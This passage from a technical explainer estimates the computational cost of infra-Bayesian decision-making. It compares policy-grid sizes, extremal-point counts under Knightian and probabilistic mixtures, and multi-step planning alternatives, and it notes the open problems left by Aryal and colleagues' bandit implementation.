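or about 2.6 × 10^10. A computer that scores a billion candidates per second would need 26 seconds to choose one action. Halving the spacing to 0.05 gives 21 values at each history and 643 times as many candidates, so the search would take more than four and a half hours.

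The number of histories matters even more, because it grows exponentially with the horizon. The table compares the size of the grid with the number of deterministic policies for two actions and two observations.

| Horizon | Histories | Deterministic policies | Policies on the grid | Time to score the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 1.9 × 10^7 | 0.02 seconds |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 | 4.2 × 10^15 | 48 days |
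| 5 | 31 | 2.1 × 10^9 | 1.9 × 10^32 | 6 × 10^15 years |

Adding actions also enlarges the grid. With three actions, there are 66 ways to divide the probability among them in steps of 0.1. Ten histories then give roughly 1.6 × 10^18 candidates, which would take about 50 years to score.

In some problems, the agent can leave out the intermediate probabilities. In the ten-situation game, where Omega rewards answering all A or all B, some deterministic policy is optimal if Omega consults each answer only once. The agent can then score the 1,024 deterministic policies and ignore the other 25.9 billion candidates.

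A grid of only deterministic policies could miss the best policy if a predictor consults the same answer more than once or the agent must guard against several environments.

### The number of evaluators

The agent makes *G* · *K* evaluations per decision, where *G* is the number of candidate policies, set by the grid, and *K* is the number of extremal points. The linear update keeps *K* from growing during the interaction, but it doesn't reduce *G* or limit the initial value of *K*.

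The initial number of corners can be large even in a bandit problem. If each of *k* arms has its own interval of possible probabilities, the set of environments has 2^*k* corners, or about a billion for 30 arms. When the intervals are independent, the agent can instead store the two ends of each interval, 60 numbers for 30 arms, and find the worst value for each arm separately.

How the agent combines hypotheses also affects *K*. Aryal and colleagues' program allows two kinds of mixture. A Knightian mixture represents uncertainty without probabilities. It takes the union of the hypotheses' sets, so it has at most as many extremal points as those sets have in total. A probabilistic mixture gives each hypothesis a weight, and each of its members combines one evaluator from every hypothesis. A probabilistic mixture of ten hypotheses with two extremal points each can therefore have up to 2^10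 = 1,024 extremal points.

With 1,024 evaluators and the grid of 2.6 × 10^10 policies, one decision would take about 2.7 × 10^13 evaluations, or more than seven hours at a billion per second. Keeping the ten hypotheses separate would reduce the number of evaluators from 1,024 to 20, because the worst case of the mixture is the weighted sum of the hypotheses' worst cases. The agent would still have to score the same number of policies.

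With the Nirvana trick, the initial set could contain 2^31 environments at horizon 5, and the update does not necessarily shrink it. If hypotheses take the policy as input, the agent doesn't have to store all these environments, but it must still run the environment's program for every candidate policy on its grid.

### Extending the agent to several decisions

Aryal and colleagues limit their implementation to stateless problems with finitely many outcomes and small hypothesis spaces, and its evaluators can't have negative weights. They leave continuous states, large hypothesis classes and function approximation, such as using neural networks instead of tables, as open problems. Their regret bounds grow linearly with the number of rounds, so the bounds don't guarantee that the average regret per round will shrink.

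They leave optimizing multi-step decisions to future work and say that some of their planned extensions are underway. For ordinary environments, such an extension doesn't need a grid. The planning algorithm in *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* chooses the action for each state separately when the states are visible and the uncertainty splits by state. With ten decision points and two actions at each, this takes 20 action evaluations instead of 2.6 × 10^10 policy evaluations. If the agent has a short list of predictor-free environments but the uncertainty doesn't split by state, it could use a linear program to find a randomized policy.

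Neither method works in general when a predictor reacts to the whole policy. For these problems, a multi-step version could replace the grid with gradient ascent, but it might stop at a local optimum.

Research on related agents has also focused on bandits. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) presents a learning algorithm called IUCB and proves upper bounds on its regret, as well as lower bounds showing how regret must grow with features of the problem. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies the computation that robust bandit problems require.
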